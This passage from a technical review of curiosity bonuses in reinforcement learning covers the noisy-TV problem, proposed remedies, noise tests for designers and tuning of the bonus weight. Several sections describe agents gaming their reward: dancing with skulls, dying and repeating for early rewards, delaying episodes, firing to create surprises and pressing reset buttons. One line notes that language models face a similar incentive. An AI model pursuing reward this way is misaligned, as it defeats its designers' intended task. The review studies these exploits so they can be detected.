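After each action, the agent computes the log of its squared prediction error and stores it in a short queue. At regular intervals, it trains the first network on its stored experience and the error model on the queue. Both terms of the bonus therefore refer to errors on outcomes the model hadn't yet trained on. At the random door, the two terms have the same average once the model has settled, so the bonus averages zero over time, although single bonuses still jump above and below zero.

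The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. In a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 possible states, LPM agents visited 1,434 states when one wall showed static, and 1,340 when the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Both were the highest counts among the methods compared. Without noise, an episodic novelty method did best, with 1,276 states. When Atari games were given actions that triggered photographs, LPM's score fell by only 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up and Down*. The method that scored highest on the clean version of *Space Invaders* scored zero on the noisy one.

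LPM can explore less than other bonuses when there is no noise to avoid. In the ordinary MountainCar, it covered 77% of the bins, against 91% for a bonus based on disagreement among an ensemble of models. In the noisy version, LPM covered 67% and the ensemble 61%, but LPM's results varied so much over the five runs (a standard deviation of about 15 points) that this lead may be due to chance.

Hou and colleagues also prove that the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. The lower bound still allows a large bonus when the information gain is small. The analysis also assumes noise of the same size everywhere, which isn't true of an otherwise quiet maze with a TV in one corner. The evidence on the noisy-TV problem therefore comes from the experiments.

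**Curiosity-Critic.** Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious goal, which is to reward the improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has seen so far. Re-checking the whole history at every step would be far too slow. But if future rewards aren't discounted, the sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one transition falls from 5 to 3, then to 2, then to 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 1, and they add up to 5 − 1. Over a whole training run, each transition therefore contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end. The agent doesn't know the final error yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

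b = e(before) − estimated final error

The critic trains on e(after), the error left after each update, and averages over similar transitions. In a predictable place, its estimate falls towards zero, so the agent earns the whole remaining error as its bonus. At a noisy TV, the estimate approaches the error that even a perfect model would make on static, so the bonus approaches zero.

The test world was a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the right half showed 200 fresh coin tosses on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and explored for 35,000 steps without any task reward. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how badly its model predicted the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

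| Bonus | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the bonuses did worse than walking at random. The poor result for one-step progress is consistent with the arithmetic at the random door, although Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the variability of single measurements. If the agent was counting cells, static can't have affected the counts, so the visit-count bonus probably failed for some other reason, perhaps because of how the policy learned from a shrinking bonus. The ranking in the table may therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as on noise.

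The critic trains on errors after the update, so it could show the same false progress as the one-step bonus. The effect was small in this test, since the critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The critic also corrects underestimates more readily than overestimates. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus stays high, the agent keeps returning, and the extra data raise the estimate. If it overestimates the noise in a place that is hard but learnable, the bonus disappears and no longer draws the agent back to collect the data that would correct the estimate.

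LPM and Curiosity-Critic are the two most recent remedies discussed here, but none of these papers compares them. LPM has results on Atari, with and without added noise, while Curiosity-Critic has results only on the grid.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had already tried in 2021 to estimate the noise directly and subtract it. The forward model in their aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) has two outputs: a prediction x̂ of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how much the outcome will vary around it. The bonus, averaged over pixels, is

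b = (x − x̂)² − η σ̂²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. In its basic form, the training loss for each pixel is

loss = (x − x̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ ln σ̂²

A larger σ̂² reduces how much errors add to the first term of the loss but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. At the random door, a model that has settled on 50:50 odds has an average squared error of 0.25 for each of the two rooms. The model learns to give 0.25 as its second output, and with η = 1 the bonus is zero.

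The team tested AMAs in grid worlds of four and six rooms. One otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without this action, AMAs and agents with a plain prediction-error bonus explored about equally well. With it, the plain agents visited far fewer states, while the number AMAs visited hardly changed. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with an action that brought up random photographs, AMAs also beat RND and inverse-dynamics features, though both did better than AMAs when there was no noise.

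The formula has a weakness that the noisy tests don't expose. The loss is lowest when σ̂² matches the average squared error, whatever causes the error. If the second output learns faster than the first, it will label a place as noisy when the agent hasn't learned it yet, and the subtraction will remove reducible error along with irreducible error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two cleanly, and that noise estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which are where a curious agent goes. The method also has two hand-set constants, and the team used different values in the grid worlds and the two games.

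Hou and colleagues later found that the AMAs bonus for random digits took about 400 steps to fade, against 150 for LPM, and that it favoured the random pairs until then. In MountainCar, AMAs covered 33% of the bins without noise and 13% with it.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

A third approach is to ask whether the agent could have predicted the outcome if it had known the random factors in advance. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gambler who bets on a six and loses. Nobody could have known beforehand that the bet would lose, but the gambler can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. Because the die roll fully explains the result, a gambler who understands the game has nothing to learn from another bet.

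The method needs three networks. The first computes a summary of whatever was unpredictable from the state, the action and the outcome. The second reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this summary, and its error is the main part of the bonus. Without a further constraint, the first network could copy the outcome into the summary, which would make every reconstruction perfect and every bonus zero. A third network therefore tests whether the summary is related to the state and action. If it is, the summary contains something the agent could have predicted, and the first network receives a penalty.

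The DeepMind team added this to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error method that had beaten human scores on hard Atari games. They tested it without task reward in a small maze with four checkpoints, under four conditions:

- With no noise, all the methods reached all four checkpoints.
- When blocks in the maze moved at random, plain BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second checkpoint. The hindsight version and RND still explored everything.
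- When random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, BYOL-Explore and RND both did worse. The hindsight version needed slightly longer but did as well as before.
- When the agent could bring up the random pixels by standing still, BYOL-Explore chose to stand still endlessly. RND suffered badly too, and the hindsight version was unaffected.

The team also ran *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky" controls, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Trained on the bonus alone, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky controls the two did equally well, so in that game the protection cost nothing. (These results come from three runs each, and the wider test on ten hard games used only one.)

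In *Bank Heist*, the natural trap ruined BYOL-Explore's score, although it had raised the ICM agent's score in the earlier study. The same kind of trap can therefore raise or lower the score.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that their bonus vanishes once training is perfect, assuming the networks can represent both the world and its noise. In practice, the separation depends on the quality of the third network's summary. If the summary leaves out some of the noise, the bonus rewards the agent for static again. If it includes too much of the predictable outcome, the agent loses its reward for things it could still learn. Neither Hou's team nor Bhaskara and Wang included the method in their comparisons, so there is no direct evidence on whether the newer progress bonuses improve on it.

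### Is RND immune to noise?

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* presents RND as a way to avoid the noisy-TV problem, because its prediction target is deterministic. In later tests, however, RND agents still got stuck in front of TVs.

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, gave an agent a portable TV in a 3D maze where the task was to find a red box. One of the agent's four actions was to watch the TV, which showed a new image of white noise each time. An agent with no bonus averaged a task reward of about 0.85, and an agent with RND did worse. The team then added a memory of past prediction errors and gave a bonus only for errors that the memory couldn't reconstruct. This improved RND's result by around 25%, to about 0.9, which puts plain RND at a little over 0.7. With the memory, the TV still gave the highest bonus of any sight the team measured in the maze, but by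 a smaller margin.

Fresh static keeps producing screens that RND has not seen. With only 50 images, the predictor can learn the target's output for each one, and the bonus fades. Mavor-Parker and colleagues similarly concluded that RND remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new states.

The network's input also matters. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, RND had the best result of the existing methods when it was given the agent's position, but one of the worst when it was given pixels. Giving RND a noise-free description of the state, such as map coordinates, avoids most of the problem, but in many tasks the agent has only images from its camera or screen.

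### Knowledge-seeking agents

Theorists have also studied how an ideal explorer would act with unlimited computation. In 2011 Laurent Orseau described a "knowledge-seeking" agent that has no task reward and tries to observe whatever it considers least likely. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he acknowledged that this agent works only in deterministic worlds and that in a random one it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

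Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, proposed an agent that maximises expected information gain. They proved that in any random environment a computer program could describe, the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. They also showed that it doesn't count noise as information, and that it avoids actions leading into traps it could never escape.

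According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two agents' objectives coincide for any set of deterministic environments. This helps explain why a prediction-error bonus can look fine for years in games with little randomness. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration with small grid worlds, shows how the agents differ when there is noise. In one world, a tile next to the starting point produces random observations, each less likely than anything else the agent expects to find. Two agents of the older type stop exploring and watch the tile incessantly, while the information-gain agent ignores it.

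The proof shows that information gain is the right target for a pure explorer, but no real system can run the agent it describes. The agent has to weigh every computable environment at once, and its starting beliefs (Solomonoff's universal prior) can't be computed exactly. The remedies above are all attempts to approximate this agent with one or two neural networks, and they fail where the approximation fails. The theory also leaves out the task reward, so it doesn't help a designer decide how much exploration is enough.

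### A noise test for designers

A designer can check a bonus against noise before relying on it. A first step is the digit test, which takes little compute and needs no agent. The designer trains the model on image pairs in which the second image is fixed and pairs in which it is random, then plots the bonus for each kind. Both curves should fall to about the same low level. The number of steps this takes roughly indicates how long noise will distract the real agent.

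The main test needs several versions of the environment, each with the same dummy action so that the agents always have the same number of actions.

| Version | How to build it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The dummy action does nothing | The bonus doesn't suit this task, even without noise |
| Always on, 50 images | One wall shows an image picked at random at each step | The bonus rewards irreducible error |
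| Always on, fresh static | The same wall shows new random pixels at each step | The bonus fades only when images repeat |
| Agent-operated, 50 images | The dummy action replaces the whole view with one of the images | The features include random effects of the agent's own actions |
| Agent-operated, fresh static | The dummy action replaces the whole view with new random pixels | Either of the two problems above, or both |
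| Random movement | An object wanders about at random | The bonus rewards unpredictable motion, even when the picture itself is clear |

The test should compare the agent with the bonus, the same agent without it, and a random agent in every version. The random agent is worth including because it beat four of the bonuses in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. Each agent should get at least five runs because the MountainCar results varied widely.

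Useful measurements for each run are the task reward, the number of different places visited (read from the simulator, since the agent's own view may be full of static), how often the agent chooses the dummy action or faces the noisy wall, and the average bonus both at the TV and away from it. *Bank Heist* shows why the score alone is not enough.

A reasonable standard for passing has three parts. The agent should visit about as many places with noise as without it, allowing for the spread between runs. It should end up choosing the dummy action no more often than a random agent would. In each noisy version, it should also earn at least as much task reward as the agent without a bonus. RND failed this third part in the maze with the portable TV.

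The noisy runs should continue well past the point where the clean ones succeed, because some of the agents in the 2018 maze would have counted as permanently trapped if the team had stopped early. If an agent recovers, the extra steps it needed show how much the noise delayed it, and the designer can compare this delay with the training budget.

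## Finding out how the agent earns its bonus

A bonus that passes the noise test can still reward useless behaviour, because an agent can often find or produce unusual events without a noisy TV. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward in an effective but unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of reward hacking, one caused by a flawed reward that the designer has to change and the other by a bug or loophole in the environment that the designer has to close. Most of the exploits below come from a flawed reward, and several depend on what happens to the bonus when an episode ends.

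### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* could reliably collect all the task rewards it had found, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* calls this "dancing with skulls" and reports similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

The paper's tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent rarely encounters them and the predictor has had little training on them. A plot of the bonus over one long episode fits this. Many of the spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, and others came when it picked up an object. Narrow escapes raised the bonus even though they don't add to the score.

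The team didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why the agent keeps dancing. The predictor also trains on the dance, so the bonus for dancing should shrink. One possible reason is that the team divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary. If prediction errors fall everywhere, this scaling partly cancels the fall, and the agent still gains by going wherever the error is largest.

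### What happens to the bonus at game over

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state on. The designer has to decide whether this return stops at game over (episodic) or continues into the next game (non-episodic).

An episodic bonus, which stops at game over, makes the agent too cautious. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe place, where the future bonus is worth 1, or try a jump that kills it four times out of five. If it survives, it reaches new rooms where the bonus is worth 4. With an episodic bonus, the jump is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent stays put. With a non-episodic bonus, dying only delays the bonus until the agent gets back to the safe place. If that takes 50 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the safe place is still worth about 0.6 after a death. The jump is then worth 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.28,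 so the agent jumps.

If the agent also counts task rewards from after game over, it can collect an early reward, die and repeat. Suppose the first reward of 1 comes 30 steps into the game and the agent can die 10 steps later. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2.2. If the agent instead plays on to a second reward of 1, which comes 200 steps after the first, and then starts again, the value is only about 0.9. An episodic task reward removes the incentive to loop, because the early reward then counts only once.

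Loops can remain within a single game. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) suspect that their agents fell into a "repetitive reward trap" in the Atari game *Venture*, where they could leave a room and re-enter it to collect the same points again.

The agent may also gain by delaying if finishing the task ends the bonus. In *Ordeal*, a small game, the player earns one point for fetching a sword and another for killing a duck, which ends the game. In a typical run, the RND agent was the first to earn one point but never earned both. *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that it kept the game going to collect more bonus. Its bonus averaged about 0.005 per step, which adds up to about 2.5 over the maximum of 500 steps, more than the 2 points available for the task.

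That sum leaves out discounting. With γ at 0.99, a steady 0.005 per step is worth at most 0.5, and the discounted point for the duck is worth more than that if the duck is under 69 steps away. The explanation therefore works only if the agent discounted the future lightly.

The sign of the bonus also affects whether an agent gains by ending an episode early. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) used the bonus α(β − C), where α sets the scale and C runs from 0 for a new view to 1 for a familiar one. With β = 0.5, familiar views earn a negative bonus, so an agent stuck among them would gain by ending the episode early. With β = 1, the bonus is never negative, so a longer episode can't reduce the total bonus. Savinov and colleagues preferred β = 0.5 when episodes had a fixed length and β = 1 when the length could vary.

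Burda and colleagues warn that the end of an episode can also reveal the task. In *Breakout*, an agent rewarded only with 1 point for every step it stays alive will get a high score, so a good result may not come from curiosity. In their tests without task reward, they hid the end of the episode from the agents. The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the familiar start of the game.

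### Two value estimates

RND's answer is to make the bonus non-episodic and the task reward episodic. A single estimate can't treat game over in two ways, but a return is a sum, so *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* splits the value into two parts:

V = V(task) + V(bonus)

The network has one output for each part, and each output has its own discount factor and its own rule for handling game over. The agent adds the two estimates when it updates its policy.

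The team then varied these choices one at a time in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Without a task reward, agents with a non-episodic bonus found more rooms than agents with an episodic one. With the task reward, they still found more rooms, but their average score was about the same. Two value estimates gave no benefit by themselves. When both returns stopped at game over, a single estimate did slightly better than two.

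The discount factors mattered more. Raising the task reward's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. At 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value. Raising the bonus's γ to 0.999 as well made the score worse. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the best setting gave quite different results when the team reran it with ten new random seeds.

Separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus prevent the die-and-repeat loop and the excessive caution. But the policy still learns from the sum of the two, so an agent can still pursue the bonus, as the one that danced with skulls did even though it had two value estimates.

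### Agents that create their own surprises

The standard controls in DMLab, a simulator of 3D mazes, include a fire button. Savinov and colleagues found that an agent with the ICM's prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. In a maze without task reward, this agent scored 72 for coverage, compared with 191 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

Removing the fire button hardly helped, and the scores became 87 and 217. The agent now tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. The team guesses that small movements change the view most near a wall, which makes the next image harder to predict. Removing one exploit may therefore only lead the agent to another.

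Savinov's team instead gave the agent a bonus only for views more than a few steps from any view it remembered from the same episode. Firing leaves the agent one step away from where it was, so firing earns no bonus. Coverage rose to 475. In mazes where the goal was always far from the start, the average task reward was 24.7 with this bonus, 11.2 with ICM and 8.6 with no bonus.

An agent can also earn its bonus by amplifying a small amount of randomness. The RND team tested a forward-model bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky controls, which randomly repeat the agent's actions. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, one repeated action decides which room appears on the screen, so the prediction error there is large. This agent's mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm with no bonus and 8,152 with RND.

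Language models have a similar incentive. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems, a reward for diversity is much easier to earn than one for correct answers.

### Capping the bonus

Capping the total bonus looks like an easy fix, because no exploit can then pay more than the cap. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped bonus modelled on bodily needs. The agent needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the agent does the matching thing. If D is the sum of the squared needs, the bonus at each step is the fall in D:

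b = D(before) − D(after)

Over an episode, the intermediate values of D cancel, leaving D at the start minus D at the end. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below zero, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total, with or without discounting.

Metoyer then turned an unused action into a reset button that set all three needs to zero. The task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents solved it in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 runs with it. A penalty of 0.01 per press helped little (agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs), but with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in every run.

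These agents' policies stayed close to random instead of approaching the best policy for their reward. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75 in total, and the best routes with the button involved only one or two presses. One plausible reason is that after a reset, the key and the door have almost no need left to relieve, so the agent loses its hints about how to solve the task. That can't be the full explanation, because in one comparison agents with no bonus solved 11 of 20 runs and agents with the button solved 1.

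*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse. An automated search had selected a bonus that helped on its training tasks, but when agents had a reset action that was absent during the search, they learned less with the bonus than with the task reward alone. A cap limits how much bonus an exploit can earn, but it doesn't stop a learning algorithm from getting stuck on one.

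### Bonuses that run out too early

The opposite failure is a bonus that disappears before the agent finds the task. Pecháč and colleagues call this a serious drawback of RND, whose predictor eventually copies the target network too well. They train the target network too, which makes it harder to copy, so the bonus fades more slowly. Their best version collected about 8.9 rewards per game in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 5.3 for RND, but the two did about equally well in *Venture*.

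In Savinov's maze without task reward, the ICM agent's coverage peaked sharply and then declined. If the first task reward lies beyond the area the agent covers at that peak, the agent may never find it.

A bonus can also run out along the path to places the agent hasn't explored. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment and gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes, explores part of the west maze and then moves to the east one. When it has finished the east maze, the unexplored part of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but too little remains on the path there to lead the agent back.

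In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated robot arm had to place an object on one of four shelves. With a count bonus, the agent found no reward in any of its ten runs per shelf, each 2 billion frames long. Detachment may be the cause, but the result alone doesn't prove it.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points to a much older remedy, Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, whose bonus for a state grows with the time since the last visit. This draws the agent back to neglected states, but the bonus never stops competing with the task reward.

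Some discoveries need an incentive that a novelty bonus rarely provides. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors but only four keys, each usable once. To finish the level, the player has to open two locked doors at the end, which means leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agent seldom earned enough bonus for saving keys to make up for that loss, and it found the strategy only by accident.

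### Exploration that can't be undone

A bad choice in a video game wastes some training time, but elsewhere it may be permanent. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm and two modes, where the agent's first action sets the mode permanently. One mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display blank. The other keeps a random display running but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. They prove that an agent always chooses the random display if it maximizes a standard surprise bonus, or a count bonus over a long enough run.

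Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more drastic result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that is still possible from its current position. The theorem says that an agent with this guarantee in every environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. It rests on three assumptions:

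- The agent has one life, with no restarts.
- The guarantee covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including random ones, so the agent can't rule any of them out in advance.
- In the real environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

The first step of the proof is that the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries some course of action five times and never again. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but a sixth try there brings maximal reward forever. The agent would keep passing up that reward, which contradicts the guarantee that it is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

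The second step is that if one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 tries. That chance tends to zero as the tries continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

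The guarantee doesn't protect the agent from traps, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does the best it can there. Exploring for information gain doesn't help either, because the theorem also applies to Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more.

An ordinary agent with a fading bonus isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in every environment, so the theorem doesn't predict its destruction. The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction might take. In practice, any method that keeps an agent both safe and capable in a dangerous environment must give up that guarantee.

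One reply is to accept a weaker kind of optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward given its current beliefs, and it may decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for the first. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. This avoids the risk of endless exploration, but if the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out.

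Another approach is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The method is only as safe as the mentor. They considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, but a person who would never carry out a complicated dangerous plan may still fail to recognize one when the agent begins it.

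Designers can also restrict exploration directly. Some methods allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, while others keep it near familiar states or let it explore in a simulator first. These methods suit a robot or a vehicle better than a bonus for reaching rare states, which may be rare because they are dangerous.

### Records that reveal exploitation

The combined reward doesn't reveal these exploits, because it rises whether the agent is earning the bonus or doing the task. More detailed records can show which is happening.

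| Record | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and task reward, logged separately | The bonus stays high while the task reward stalls | The agent is living off the bonus |
| The same two logs | The bonus is almost gone and the task reward is still zero | The bonus ran out too early |
| Bonus by place and by action | One place or action still brings in most of the bonus late in training | A loop such as firing or dancing with skulls |
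| Episode length | Most episodes reach the time limit although the goal is within reach | Delaying |
| Episode length and time of each reward | Short episodes with the same early reward each time | Dying and repeating |

The *Ordeal* study logged the bonus, the task reward and the number of steps separately. Only the two methods with the highest bonuses had episodes that never became shorter, which is the study's best evidence that agents were delaying.

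Metoyer turned such signs into fixed rules. An agent counts as farming if it collects more than five repeated bonuses per episode, for example by dropping and picking up the key. Otherwise, it counts as prolonging if its median episode reaches the time limit. A separate label marks agents that press the reset button at least once per episode. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but choosing them before training prevents a designer from explaining away a bad result.

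A sudden jump in episode length can also point to a fault in the environment. When Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew longer until the emulator began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

Logs work best for catching exploits that the designer has already thought of, so somebody should also watch complete episodes, including the ones with the highest bonus. Watching episodes revealed the skull dance, the firing and the attraction to walls. Savinov's team watched an agent with an ideal novelty bonus, which used the agent's true map position to reward it for covering new ground. In a task of collecting good objects, the agent scored 8.97, compared with 9.41 without a bonus. In the videos, it sometimes ran around too much and left good objects behind.

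## Setting the weight of the bonus

The right bonus weight λ depends on the size of the task reward, on how far away it is and on the discount factor γ, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 on its tenth step, which ends the episode. Somewhere else it can collect a weighted bonus b (λ times the raw bonus) on every step for ever. The two returns are

goal: γ⁹ × 1

bonus: b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

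With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.914 and the bonus 100b, so the best policy abandons the goal once b exceeds about 0.009. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 0.991 and the bonus 1,000b, so the limit on b drops to about 0.001. A designer who makes this change to help the agent plan further ahead therefore has to cut the weight to about a ninth. RND avoids this by using separate discount factors. With 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, the limit stays at about 0.01.

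For a goal worth R on step n, the limit is

b* = (1 − γ) γⁿ⁻¹ R

| Goal | γ | Largest safe b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point on step 10 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 1 point on step 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 point on step 100 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 1 point on step 500 | 0.99 | 0.00007 |
| 100 points on step 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

A weight that gives b = 0.005 is safe for the first goal but too large for the next three. For the last goal, b is 1/180 of the limit, and a bonus that small may do little to steer the agent among rewards of that size.

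A fading bonus eventually drops below the limit, but this can take many visits. With λ = 0.1 and a count bonus of 1/√N, the agent has to visit each state about 120 times before the weighted bonus b falls below 0.009, and about 10,000 times before it falls below 0.001.

Published weights vary even more than those in the table. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) lists the weights used in earlier papers for two episodic bonuses. For E3B, the weight was 1.0 in MiniHack and 0.000003 in the shooting game VizDoom. For NovelD, it was 0.1 in small grid worlds and 100 in *NetHack*. Part of the spread arises because some teams normalised the bonus before multiplying it by λ and others didn't.

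### Evidence of distraction

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of how well a tuned weight carries over to other games. Earlier papers had paired each new bonus with a different learning algorithm and amount of training. This study used the Rainbow algorithm and 200 million frames of training for every bonus. The researchers tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then ran it on other games with the same settings and compared it with an agent that explored only with the ε-greedy rule.

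In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ε-greedy agent did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. The 2016 pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000, as high as any newer bonus. In the other five games considered hard to explore, the bonuses didn't visibly improve scores, and in *Gravitar* the ε-greedy agent scored clearly higher. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that these games had seemed hard because older learners were weak.

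In the easy games, the pseudo-count agent scored below the ε-greedy agent everywhere except in *Seaquest*, while RND and ICM matched the ε-greedy agent. The paper concludes that bonuses are generally detrimental in easy games, which is stronger than these results support, since only one of the three kinds of bonus clearly lowered scores. A weight tuned on *Asterix* might also have done no harm in that game. The RND agent lacked the extra techniques from the original RND paper, such as separate value estimates, so the test may underestimate RND.

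*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test on 61 Atari games with a different learner, PPO. The test used the single RND weight that worked best across games. A run with the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring a run without it (95% interval 46–52%), so on average the bonus made no difference. It still had large effects in individual games. It raised the mean score from 0.2 to 2,280 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered it from 13,416 to 3,972 in *James Bond*.

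Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to distraction and demonstrate it in a small grid world. A spot at the top of the map gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there. Along a corridor at the bottom, red dots appear in new random places each episode, so they always look novel. Over five runs, the RND agent was drawn to the dots and earned less than an agent with no bonus.

The loss in *James Bond* is harder to explain this way. The team estimated that the weighted bonus would match the task reward in size only at a λ of about 23, but the main comparison used λ = 1. When they varied λ in this game, agents with a large weight beat agents with a very small one. Rescaling the task reward also brought the score back to 13,474 with the bonus still in place. The drop may therefore come more from mixing two rewards of very different sizes than from the agent pursuing novelty at the expense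 of points.

*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that ICM, RND and a third bonus can all hinder learning when the task reward is dense and so already easy to learn from, whether or not the bonus is normalised. This result comes from a side experiment in a single environment.

Malegaonkar and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path to a goal. Each episode has a new path, which the agent has to find by trial and error and remember, because a step off it sends the agent back to the start. They tested five kinds of memory network with ten runs each. When the agent earned 0.1 for every step of progress along the path, adding E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks, including RetNet, which fell from 75% to 61%. NovelD, which rewards only first visits, did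 much less damage and raised the success rate of another network, GatedDeltaNet, from 67% to 82%.

Benchmarks that tune the weight for each method don't measure this risk. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four bonuses on MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks. They took the weights from earlier work or from a grid search, so their results show how each bonus performs with a well-chosen weight. One of the four bonuses rewards the agent for learning distinguishable skills. Because this bonus could conflict with the task reward, they trained the agent on the bonus alone and then fine-tuned the agent on the task, rather than adding the two rewards together.

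### The August 2026 sweep

Malegaonkar and colleagues chose their weight by sweeping it on the version of MysteryPath where only the goal earns a reward. The table gives success rates with E3B:

| Bonus weight λ | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| 0.01 | 0.370 | 0.280 | 0.120 |
| 0.03 | 0.475 | 0.292 | 0.133 |

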